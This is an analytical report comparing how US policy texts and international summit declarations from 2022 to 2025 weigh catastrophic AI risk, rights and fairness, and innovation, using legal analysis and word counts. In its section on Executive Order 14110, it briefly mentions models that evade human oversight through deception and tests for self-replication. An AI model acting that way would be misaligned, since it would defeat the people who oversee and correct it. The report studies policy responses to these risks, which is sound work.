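# Catastrophic risk versus rights and fairness in government AI policy texts, 2022–2025

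## The documents, the competing framings and how weight can be measured

Between October 2022 and July 2025, the United States government and three international summits issued a series of policy texts on artificial intelligence. The texts name different harms and propose different remedies. Some deal mostly with people whom automated systems treat unfairly, some with AI that could help someone build a weapon, and some with the drawbacks of regulating a young industry too early. It is disputed whether governments shifted their attention over these years from rights and fairness to catastrophic risk, or from both to innovation.

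Two of the texts show how widely the framings can differ. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper with five principles on safety, discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human decision-maker. The officials who announced it, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in a post also titled *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, described people who had already been harmed: older Americans who lost health benefits when an algorithm changed, fathers whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and Black patients who missed a kidney transplant because an AI system underrated their risk. Thirteen months later, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety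 Summit* (2023). They wrote mostly about harms that might happen, including the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The contrast between the Blueprint and Bletchley is weak evidence of a shift in priorities. A White House science office wrote the Blueprint for the American public, whereas the British government convened the Bletchley summit to discuss the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Texts with such different purposes would name different harms even if nobody's priorities had changed. Comparing one summit with the next, or one president's orders with his successor's, gives better evidence of change over time.

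### Three framings, and inclusion language

A text has a *catastrophic-risk framing* when it treats AI mainly as a possible source of very large harm, such as help with biological weapons or systems that escape human control. The Bletchley sentence is one example. Another is the definition of "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Federal Register*, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The term covers large general models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety, and the listed dangers include a model that evades human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

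A *rights-and-fairness framing* presents AI mainly as a possible source of discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions about people. The second principle of the Blueprint, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, begins "You should not face discrimination by algorithms". Algorithmic discrimination, in this sense, occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats people worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex.

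An *innovation framing* presents AI mainly as a source of growth, adoption and national advantage that rules may hold back. President Trump's Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025, published in the *Federal Register* as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the country in its one-sentence policy section "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

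*Inclusion language* is wording about sharing AI's benefits, digital divides and developing countries. The first priority in the February 2025 Paris summit statement, published in full on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, is "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". Inclusion language sounds similar to fairness language but needs a separate count because the two address different problems. A government can help a country that lacks computing power while ignoring a loan applicant whom a biased system turns down, or the reverse. A combined count would not show whether summit drafters had replaced fairness with inclusion.

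Most of the texts mix framings. The Bletchley Declaration calls fairness, bias mitigation and privacy "critically important" and also recommends a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), agreed six months later, calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". The comparison therefore has to be about how much weight a document gives each framing, since asking only whether a framing is present is rarely useful.

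### The documents and their legal force

At the AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration on 21 May 2024, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement the next day (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). His administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) on 23 July 2025 (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025).

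| Document | Date | Issuer | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | 4 October 2022 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Non-binding guidance | On an archive site that the White House no longer updates |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | President Biden | Executive order | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Political declaration | No expiry date; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
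| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Political declaration | No expiry date |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Political declaration | Not withdrawn |
| Executive Order 14148 | 20 January 2025 | President Trump | Executive order | Its revocation of Order 14110 stands |
| Executive Order 14179 | 23 January 2025 | President Trump | Executive order | In force; a December 2025 order builds on it |
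| Paris Statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Political declaration | No expiry date |
| America's AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | White House | Plan made up of recommendations | Policy of the administration in office |

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, based on powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. Biden could therefore use Order 14110 to require the Commerce Department to write guidelines for safe AI within 270 days, but he could not instruct companies in the same way. To get information from AI developers, he relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some power over industry for national defense. Under that act, he directed the department to require companies building potential dual-use foundation models to report on training,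 security and test results. He set an interim threshold of more than 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulatory agencies, so Biden could only encourage them to take part in its work on critical infrastructure. AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws and policy documents, lists the order as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* and classes it as applying primarily to government.

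A president cannot use an executive order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and the standard closing clauses, which appear in Order 14179 among others, deny private parties any new right to enforce the order in court. An order also cannot bind the next president. Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 with a single line in Order 14148, the 59th of its 78 revocations. Sources disagree about which order did this. The *Federal Register*'s *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order Trump issued that December, attributes the revocation to Order 14179. His own report to Congress nine months earlier, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), names Order 14148, and the text of that order confirms this. Order 14179 started a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order, because guidance and rules that agencies have already issued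 remain in effect after the order behind them is revoked.

Summit declarations do not bind the governments that sign them. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to member states' representatives written before the Paris summit, classes the planned text as a "non-binding instrument". The wording of the Bletchley Declaration fits that status: governments "resolve", "recognise" and "encourage", and may differ according to "national circumstances". A declaration can still establish a shared vocabulary, publicly commit governments to another meeting and give a minister something to cite when asking for a budget, but these effects depend on what each government does afterwards.

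The Blueprint has less formal standing than either. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated in the paper's legal disclaimer that it was non-binding and did not constitute US government policy. It still had some influence, since Biden named it in Order 14110 among the steps his administration would build on. The Action Plan's standing is harder to classify. The White House described its contents as policy recommendations and assigned many of them to named agencies, but agencies can carry them out only under authority they already have.

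### Why people speak of two camps

The idea of two opposed camps owes a lot to a public quarrel in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days. They argued that AI was already causing harm through the acts of people and companies, who were exploiting workers, taking data, spreading large amounts of synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to make those companies transparent and accountable. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the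 risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The underlying disagreement was about evidence. Gebru and her co-authors could cite documented harms, while the signatories of the extinction statement were asking governments to act on a forecast, arguing that waiting for documented harms would mean acting too late. Someone who sees the problem in a company's conduct will therefore want audits and liability, while someone who sees it in what a future model might be able to do will want tests before release or limits on training.

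*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares existential-risk proponents and critical AI scholars with a third group, "accelerationists", who regard regulation as a threat to progress. It draws on one manifesto-style text from each group: a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen. The three groups match the three framings fairly well, but one text per group is a small sample, and no government wrote any of them. Organizations publish manifestos to set themselves apart, so a reader who starts from them will tend to find sharp divisions.

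People who work on these problems do not always fit into one camp. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directed a research programme at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which would seem to place him in the catastrophic-risk camp. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he welcomed the agreement on catastrophic harm, but also insisted that attention to frontier AI "must not detract from the crucial work" of dealing with bias, privacy and similar problems in systems already in use, many of which affect vulnerable communities. Although the camps fairly describe an argument between advocates, they are a poor basis for guessing what a government text contains.

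### Three hypotheses

Three accounts of what happened between 2022 and 2025 are worth testing, and each would leave different traces.

- **Shift.** Attention moved from rights and fairness to catastrophic risk. If so, wording and duties about discrimination should shrink as those about frontier models grow, and much of the change should be visible by 2024, before the US presidency changed hands.
- **Double loss.** Both framings lost to innovation. In that case the 2025 texts should have less of each than their predecessors, and the growth should be in passages on adoption, infrastructure and national advantage.
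- **Renaming.** One framing survived under another name. Here the old vocabulary should disappear while the work continues. The contents list of the Action Plan gives some reason to take this seriously: it has no heading on catastrophic risk, but it does have one on evaluating "National Security Risks in Frontier Models" and another on biosecurity.

These can be true of different years or places. Governments might have shifted toward catastrophic risk up to 2024 and then dropped both concerns, or the summits might have moved in a different direction from the US government.

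### Four measures of weight

The easiest measure is to count words, adjusting for the length of each text. It works on every document in the table, but it gives a passing mention the same weight as a duty. "Discrimination" in an introductory list of harms counts once, and so does "biological" in a provision that companies must obey. Some words also mean different things to different authors. In Order 14179, Trump objected to ideological "bias", which has little to do with a hiring tool that marks down women. "Safe" in the Blueprint covers a hospital system that fails its patients, which is a very different problem from a model that helps to make a weapon.

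Placement is a second kind of evidence, if drafters put first what matters most to them. But they may not do so consistently, even within one document. In the opening section of Order 14110, Biden listed fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation near the start of his list of harms and national security at the end. The next section suggests the opposite priority, with safety and security as the first of eight principles and equity and civil rights as the fourth.

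Counting tasks and deadlines gets closer to what a government intends to do. The usual unit is the time-boxed requirement, a task in an executive order that officials must finish by a stated date. But this method counts every task equally, even though some matter far more than others. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from developers of the largest models, and gave the Treasury 150 days to publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. The method is also nearly useless for the Blueprint and the summit texts, which contain hardly any tasks of this kind, so a low count there doesn't show a lack of concern.

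The last measure is survival, meaning what a new government keeps when it could discard everything. Keeping a predecessor's programme takes more commitment than repeating its phrases. But governments also discard things for reasons unrelated to the framing. Trump revoked Order 14110 along with orders on COVID-19 testing, clean cars and the line of succession at the Treasury. The reasons he gave in the opening of Order 14148, which made the revocations, concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and don't mention AI. The revocation alone therefore shows almost nothing about which parts of Biden's order he objected to. The review under Order 14179 is better evidence, because officials had to identify the specific agency actions that stood in the way of the new policy.

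## The wording of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Executive Order 14110

The same administration issued the Blueprint and Executive Order 14110 about a year apart, so a change of government cannot explain the differences between them. Some of the differences come from genre. The Blueprint is addressed to the public and describes what "you should" be able to expect from an automated system, while the Order mainly directs cabinet secretaries and sets out what each of them "shall" do. The Order therefore sounds firmer on almost every subject, including discrimination.

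### Five principles for automated systems

The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Nelson and colleagues defined its scope by effects on people because they thought fairly simple software could do the same kinds of harm as advanced AI. The scope includes a formula that decides who gets home care and a facial recognition camera at the door of a housing complex.

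In the Blueprint's first principle, "safe and effective" mostly means that a system works as its makers promised and does not hurt the people exposed to it. Developers should consult affected communities, test the system in conditions close to real use, compare it with the existing human procedure and keep monitoring it after release. They should also be prepared not to release it, depending on the test results. One case behind this principle is a sepsis prediction model installed in hundreds of hospitals. An independent study found that it performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore staff out with false alerts. In another case, delivery drivers lost bonuses because cameras in their vans penalized them when other cars cut them off.

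The second principle concerns algorithmic discrimination, which the Blueprint defines broadly. The protected traits include race, sex, religion, age, disability, gender identity, veteran status and genetic information. The definition covers any system that "contributes to" the outcome, and a harmful impact is enough even if nobody deliberately treated the groups differently.

A widely used healthcare algorithm shows why impacts matter. Its designers used the past cost of each patient's care to predict future need. Black patients generally had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm underestimated their need. This can happen even when the algorithm is never given a patient's race. The Blueprint therefore asks developers to check for proxies, which are data that correlate with demographic traits, to compare outcomes across groups,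 and to publish their findings in an algorithmic impact assessment. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination says that such discrimination "may violate legal protections", so some of what it covers may be lawful.

The other three principles cover privacy, explanation and human help. Developers should collect only the data they strictly need, and nobody should use continuous surveillance in workplaces, schools or housing where it is likely to limit people's rights. People should know when a system has contributed to a decision about them, and why. In high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, "only fully transparent models should be used". Taken literally, this would keep large neural networks out of bail and sentencing, since their developers cannot explain their full behavior in advance. People should be able to opt out and deal with a human instead where appropriate, and a human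 should consider any high-risk decision, such as a prison sentence, before it takes effect.

The Blueprint sets demanding standards, but nobody had to obey them. In the launch statement, Nelson and colleagues relied on persuasion, suggesting that project managers could use the Blueprint as a checklist, parents could take its questions to school administrators, and policymakers could turn it into law. The disclaimer stating that the document is not binding also exempts all lawful government activity, including law enforcement and intelligence work. Several of the harms the Blueprint describes came from police software, so the exemption covers some of the conduct it criticizes.

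### What the Blueprint leaves out

The Blueprint's 73 pages do not contain the words "catastrophe" or "extinction", or discuss AI that escapes human control. "Weapons" appears only in the endnotes, in the title of Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The Blueprint comes closest to very large harm in an appendix of systems that the principles should cover, where Nelson and colleagues listed electrical grid controls, traffic control and industrial emissions algorithms. They also wrote that nobody should design a system with a "reasonably foreseeable possibility of endangering your safety or the safety of your community". That sentence could cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen, but none of the examples around it are of that kind.

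The Blueprint has a good deal about people failing to control software. In one case, a hospital's system confused a patient's medication history with her dog's and denied her pain relief. Even after she tracked down the cause, the doctors, who had the power to override the system, were afraid to do so. Training staff and giving them clear authority would help with that problem, but it would help much less with a model that deceives the people supervising it.

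Timing explains part of the gap. The White House released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and made large language models familiar to the public. The Blueprint describes chatbots as customer service tools that pass difficult requests to a person. But timing cannot explain all of the gap, because some researchers had already been warning about catastrophic risk from AI for years.

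The way the White House science office gathered evidence probably also shaped the Blueprint. It asked the public about "algorithmic and data-driven harms", and its six panels covered consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and healthcare. Timnit Gebru, who later became a leading critic of the 2023 pause letter, spoke on the democratic values panel. A formal request for information on biometric technology drew 130 responses. The office also met companies, including DeepMind, but the published lists of participants do not include the Future of Life Institute. An inquiry of this kind was likely to produce a document about discrimination and surveillance, so the Blueprint's silence on catastrophe is weak evidence that the administration had considered the subject and dismissed it.

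### First reactions to the Blueprint

On the day of the launch, Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) described federal regulation of AI as "minimal or nonexistent". Rights groups mostly judged the Blueprint against that background and welcomed it. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called it "a significant step" in EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022). He also said the White House now had to build a framework to put the principles into practice, and that the government's own systems had to meet them.

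The Nexus of Privacy's blog post *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* collects other early responses. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union praised the principles and asked that there be "no loopholes or carve-outs". Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, also applauded but worried that the disclaimer held police and national security agencies to softer rules. Meredith Whittaker and three other critics objected to the warnings against "continuous" and "unchecked" surveillance because the wording seemed to treat surveillance in general as normal. In *Wired*, Khari Johnson pointed out that the Blueprint gave the government no power over large technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce also had concerns.

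This praise is not very surprising, because EPIC had co-hosted one of the panels, and the American Civil Liberties Union and Upturn had both given the science office their views. The criticism is more useful, because the rights groups and *Wired* both found that the Blueprint couldn't compel companies and that it exempted the police. The Nexus of Privacy post quotes nobody from the groups concerned with catastrophic risk, but its focus on algorithmic justice would explain that.

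### Safety and equity in the Order's opening sections

The sequence of harms listed in the opening of *Executive Order 14110* (*Federal Register*, 2023) is weak evidence of how Biden ranked them. The list starts with "societal harms", giving fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation as examples, then moves to harm to workers and competition, and ends with national security. Discrimination's place near the start could suggest a rights-and-fairness framing, but it is one of several examples within the first item, and writers often save the gravest item for last.

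The sequence of the eight principles in Executive Order 14110 is also an unclear guide to which framing has more weight. Safety comes first, but more of the principles belong largely to the rights-and-fairness framing: equity, the fifth principle on consumers, and the sixth on privacy and civil liberties.

In principle 2(a) of Executive Order 14110, Biden required AI to be "safe and secure" and named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks. His remedies were technical ones, namely standardized evaluations, testing before use, monitoring afterwards and labels for AI-generated content. He said these should address the risks "without unduly reducing" the benefits of AI.

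The wording of Principle 2(d) is angrier. Biden wrote that his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" the use of AI to disadvantage people who already lack equal opportunity. He also wrote about harm that had already happened: "From hiring to housing to healthcare, we have seen what happens". He called for "rigorous regulation" and for holding developers and users to account, and he did not caution here against reducing the benefits of AI. It would be hard to argue from the wording alone that he cared less about discrimination than about weapons. The two framings differ more in the legal tools he attached to each.

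### The dual-use foundation model

The strongest of those tools depends on the Order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model has trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels. It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The *Federal Register* text gives three examples of how a model could do so:

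- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The third example could describe either a model that deceives its developers or a person who uses a model to avoid supervision. The drafters seem to have had the first at least partly in mind, because another part of the Order calls for companies to report what their tests have shown about "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". A model meets the definition even if users receive it with safeguards against the dangerous capabilities.

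None of the three examples involves discrimination. A biased lending model could do serious damage and still fall well outside the definition, because it is too small and specialized and causes a different kind of harm.

### What Section 4.2 required of companies

In Section 4.2, Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one. Under the Defense Production Act, the company would have to give the government ongoing reports on its training activity, including how it protected training from sophisticated attackers. The reports would also cover who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the company protected the weights. They would include the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and any measures the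 company had taken in response.

Companies were to follow guidance on red-teaming from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards laboratory. Until that guidance existed, once the Commerce Secretary required reports, companies had to include any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. They did not have to include tests for bias, even though the Order's definition of red-teaming lists "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws to look for. The standards laboratory could have added such tests later.

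The definition depends on what a model can do, which is hard to know before it is built. Biden's interim thresholds, 10²⁶ training operations in general and 10²³ for biological models, avoided this problem. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The interim rule covered clusters in a single data center with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

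At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations, the general reporting threshold for models, in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, so training a reportable model would take longer, probably weeks. At that maximum speed, the cluster would pass the lower threshold for biological models in less than seventeen minutes. Biden was evidently more worried about a small model trained on biological data than about an equally small one trained on text.

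The second part of Section 4.2 concerned companies that rent out computing power. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The rules would also require foreign resellers of the providers' services to verify their customers' identities. This part relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared national emergency.

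These are all duties to provide information. Section 4.2 did not require companies to pass a test, get a license or hold back a dangerous model. The Blueprint was stricter on this point because it called on developers to treat non-release as a real option after testing. But its advice was voluntary, while companies covered by Section 4.2 had to report.

### Section 7 and civil rights

Section 7 of the order begins with criminal justice. Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights laws where AI was involved, and to have the heads of federal civil rights offices meet within 90 days. Within a year the Attorney General also had to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prison management and forensic analysis. The report had to cover how AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate, and what safeguards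 and limits its use needed.

The order's section on public benefits is closest to the Blueprint. Biden gave the Health Secretary 180 days to publish a plan for how states and localities should use automated systems in programs such as health coverage. Under the *Federal Register* text, the plan had to promote notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials, appeals to human reviewers, and analysis of whether the systems produced "equitable and just outcomes". The Agriculture Secretary had to issue similar guidance for the department's own benefit programs. Notice, human appeals, and testing for unfair results are three of the main protections in the Blueprint, and the order required officials to act on them by a set date.

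The last part deals with the wider economy. The Labor Secretary had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. The Housing Secretary had 180 days to explain how existing law applied to tenant screening and targeted housing advertisements. For mortgage lending and property appraisal, Biden could only encourage two independent regulators, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to consider requiring the firms they supervise to check their models for bias.

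### Which framing could bind private firms

AGORA's editors labeled both the Blueprint and the Order as applying primarily to government. That label fits the Order as a whole, but comparing the provisions shows an important exception.

| Provision of the Order | Who had to act | Consequence for private firms |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2, large models and computing clusters | Commerce Secretary | A new duty to report, under the Defense Production Act |
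| 4.2, foreign customers of cloud providers | Commerce Secretary | New duties once the department made the rules, under emergency economic powers |
| 4.4, suppliers of made-to-order DNA and RNA | Agencies that fund life-science research | Federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that followed a screening framework |
| 7.2, public benefits | Health and Agriculture Secretaries | Nothing direct; the plan and guidance concerned state and local programs |
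| 7.3, hiring | Labor Secretary | Guidance for federal contractors |
| 7.3, mortgage lending and appraisal | Nobody; Biden encouraged two independent regulators | Bias checks, if the regulators chose to require them |
| 7.3, tenant screening and housing advertisements | Housing Secretary | Guidance on laws already in force |

Sections 4 and 7 of Executive Order 14110 both contain deadlines, but only Section 4, on security, created new obligations for AI developers. Section 7, on civil rights, mostly instructed agencies. This difference is the best textual evidence that catastrophic risk carried more weight in the Order.

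Even without an executive order, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibited landlords and lenders from discriminating, whatever software they used. Landlords could not treat the Housing Secretary's explanation of how the Fair Housing Act covered tenant screening as optional advice, because courts could enforce the Act. Before the Order, no comparable general law required developers to tell the government about large training runs. The two sections differ partly because Biden was filling a legal gap in one and pointing to existing law in the other.

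Existing statutes also limited what President Biden could order. The Defense Production Act concerns national defense, so it could support a demand for information about biological weapons far more easily than a demand for bias tests on hiring software. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had already acknowledged in 2022 that some of its protections would need new laws. Without help from Congress, even a president who cared equally about both kinds of harm might well have written an order with much the same imbalance.

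### Whether the Order replaced the rights agenda

The Order gives only limited support to the view that the two texts mark a handover, with the administration starting from civil rights in 2022 and moving on to frontier AI after ChatGPT. Biden cited the Blueprint in principle 2(d), though the citation alone proves only that he had not disowned it. The benefits provisions are stronger evidence against a handover, since they turned parts of the Blueprint into work that officials had to finish. Section 7 also required agencies to follow the budget office's coming guidance on the government's own use of AI.

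The Order also used older meanings of safety. In Section 8, Biden told the Health Secretary to set up an "AI safety program" to track clinical errors, including harm to patients through "bias or discrimination". Nelson and colleagues had meant this kind of hospital error when they wrote about unsafe systems. They had also described apps that create fake nude images of real women. In Section 4, among the provisions on weapons and cyberattacks, Biden asked for a report on ways to stop AI from producing such images.

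The Order kept less of what the Blueprint asked of private companies. The Blueprint called for developers to test any automated system for discrimination before it was sold or used, and to publish the results where possible. It also called for workplaces free of continuous surveillance. The Order left the testing for lending and housing regulators to consider, and directed the Labor Department to write "principles and best practices" on workplace monitoring. Its provisions on private firms do not include the Blueprint's general right to opt out in favor of a human.

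The rights agenda therefore continued mainly where the government was spending its own money or enforcing existing law. This only partly fits the shift hypothesis. The Order addressed catastrophic risk, which the 2022 Blueprint had not, and used its strongest legal tool for it. But duties concerning discrimination also grew, from none in the Blueprint to a whole section of the Order. Trump revoked the Order in January 2025, which ended both sets of instructions.

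### What each side had asked for

Neither side got everything it wanted. After the Blueprint, Butler had asked for a framework to put its principles into practice and for government systems to meet them, and the benefits provisions partly met these requests. Moore's request for no carve-outs had less success. Biden asked for a report on AI in criminal justice, which might or might not lead to limits on its use, and he left military and intelligence uses to a separate national security memorandum. That memorandum was supposed to cover how to manage risks to people's rights, but national security officials would oversee the drafting.

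The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 was the clearest public list of safety advocates' demands. Besides the pause, its signatories wanted governments to track highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power, and they wanted watermarks to distinguish real content from synthetic. The Order moved toward these last three requests by requiring reports on models and computing clusters and planning guidance on labeling AI-generated content. The signatories also wanted a system of auditing and certification, and liability for harm caused by AI. On auditing, the Order went no further than guidelines and benchmarks, and Section 4.2 contained no pause, certification or new liability. A company that found in testing that its model could help someone build a biological weapon had to report the result to the government, but the Order did not forbid it to release the model.

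## Word counts across the summit declarations, from Bletchley to Paris

The best evidence about Executive Order 14110 was the duties it created. The summit texts create hardly any duties, so we can compare mostly their wording. Word counts suit these texts better than they suit the two American ones, because all the summit texts are short statements that governments negotiated at successive meetings in one series. But in texts this short, one sentence can decide the result.

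### Counting rules and results

The four texts from 2023 to 2025 are *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) and the final version of the Paris Statement from the Prime Minister of Canada's website. The last column of the table covers the declaration governments endorsed at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

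The counts exclude titles, section headings, paragraph numbers, closing lists of countries and the annex to the Seoul Declaration, and treat a hyphenated compound as one word. Counts of "risk" include "risks" and "risk-based", and counts of "innovation" include "pro-innovation" but not "innovative". The figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words. For example, the Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" 18 times in 1,135 words, a rate of 15.9.

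| | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,135 | 682 | 1,771 | 796 | 891 |
| risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 22 (12.4) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| safety | 12 (10.6) | 8 (11.7) | 20 (11.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| frontier | 8 (7.0) | 2 (2.9) | 13 (7.3) | 0 | 0 |
| catastrophic | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| severe | 0 | 0 | 8 (4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| fairness, bias | 2 (1.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
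| discrimination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| human rights | 3 (2.6) | 1 (1.5) | 2 (1.1) | 3 (3.8) | 0 |
| inclusive, inclusivity | 6 (5.3) | 5 (7.3) | 6 (3.4) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| digital divide(s), developing countries | 2 (1.8) | 1 (1.5) | 3 (1.7) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| innovation | 2 (1.8) | 3 (4.4) | 7 (4.0) | 3 (3.8) | 3 (3.4) |

The fall in "risk" is the firmest result. The rate drops from 15.9 at Bletchley and 12.4 in the Seoul ministers' text to 1.3 at Paris, and no reasonable change to the counting rules would reverse that. "Safety" falls by more than half between Seoul and Paris. The result for fairness is much less certain because it rests on two words in a single Bletchley sentence, without which the counts would show no loss of fairness vocabulary.

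Excluding the annex affects the results more than any other counting rule. The Seoul leaders agreed to the annex together with their declaration, and it uses "safety" 14 times in 431 words about scientific cooperation. Including it would raise the Seoul Declaration's rate for "safety" from 11.7 to 19.8, easily the highest in the table, and lower its rate for "inclusive" and "inclusivity" from 7.3 to 4.5. A writer could therefore include the annex to present Seoul as a second safety summit, or omit it to present Seoul as the start of a turn toward inclusion. Counting titles would have a smaller effect, adding one use of "inclusive" or "inclusivity" to each of the two Seoul texts and to the Paris text.

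Word counts can also depend on which copy of a declaration is searched. The Japanese foreign ministry's file of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* often has a lower-case L in place of the capital I in "AI". A reader would hardly notice, but a computer search of the declaration's nine paragraphs for "AI safety" would find only one of the phrase's seven occurrences.

### Bletchley's rights list and its frontier paragraph

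Most of the rights vocabulary in the Bletchley Declaration is in its third paragraph. There the governments wrote that AI poses significant risks in "domains of daily life", which they had listed as housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had covered much the same settings. The governments also welcomed the recognition that ten matters needed attention, among them human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy.

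However, the work they welcomed was already under way "in existing fora and other relevant initiatives". They called the issues urgent but did not promise any new work specifically on fairness or bias.

The next paragraph is about frontier AI, for which the governments did make plans. They distinguished deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning models that do not do what people want. Later in the text, they set an agenda of identifying shared risks and building national policies to deal with them, and resolved to support an international research network on frontier safety. The passages mainly about frontier AI run to about 470 words, while the paragraph with the rights list has 106. This comparison doesn't depend on which terms are counted, and the difference in length fits the summit's purpose.

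The phrase "human rights" appears three times, but only its use in the list of ten matters clearly refers to something that AI might endanger. Elsewhere the governments welcomed international cooperation that protects human rights and hoped that AI would help people enjoy them.

### Seoul's three goals and its promise of thresholds

The Seoul leaders presented safety, innovation and inclusivity as goals of equal standing. They repeated some version of this slogan in five of their nine paragraphs, and the Seoul Declaration uses the words "innovation", "inclusive" and "inclusivity" only as part of it. This repetition explains why the declaration has the highest rate in the row for inclusion words, at 7.3. The leaders also included some substance on digital divides and on linguistic and gender diversity, but much less than the rate implies.

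The ministers, meeting a day later, gave each goal its own heading but not equal space. They wrote 686 words on safety, 345 on innovation and 267 on inclusivity, and most of their closing passage on next steps is also about safety.

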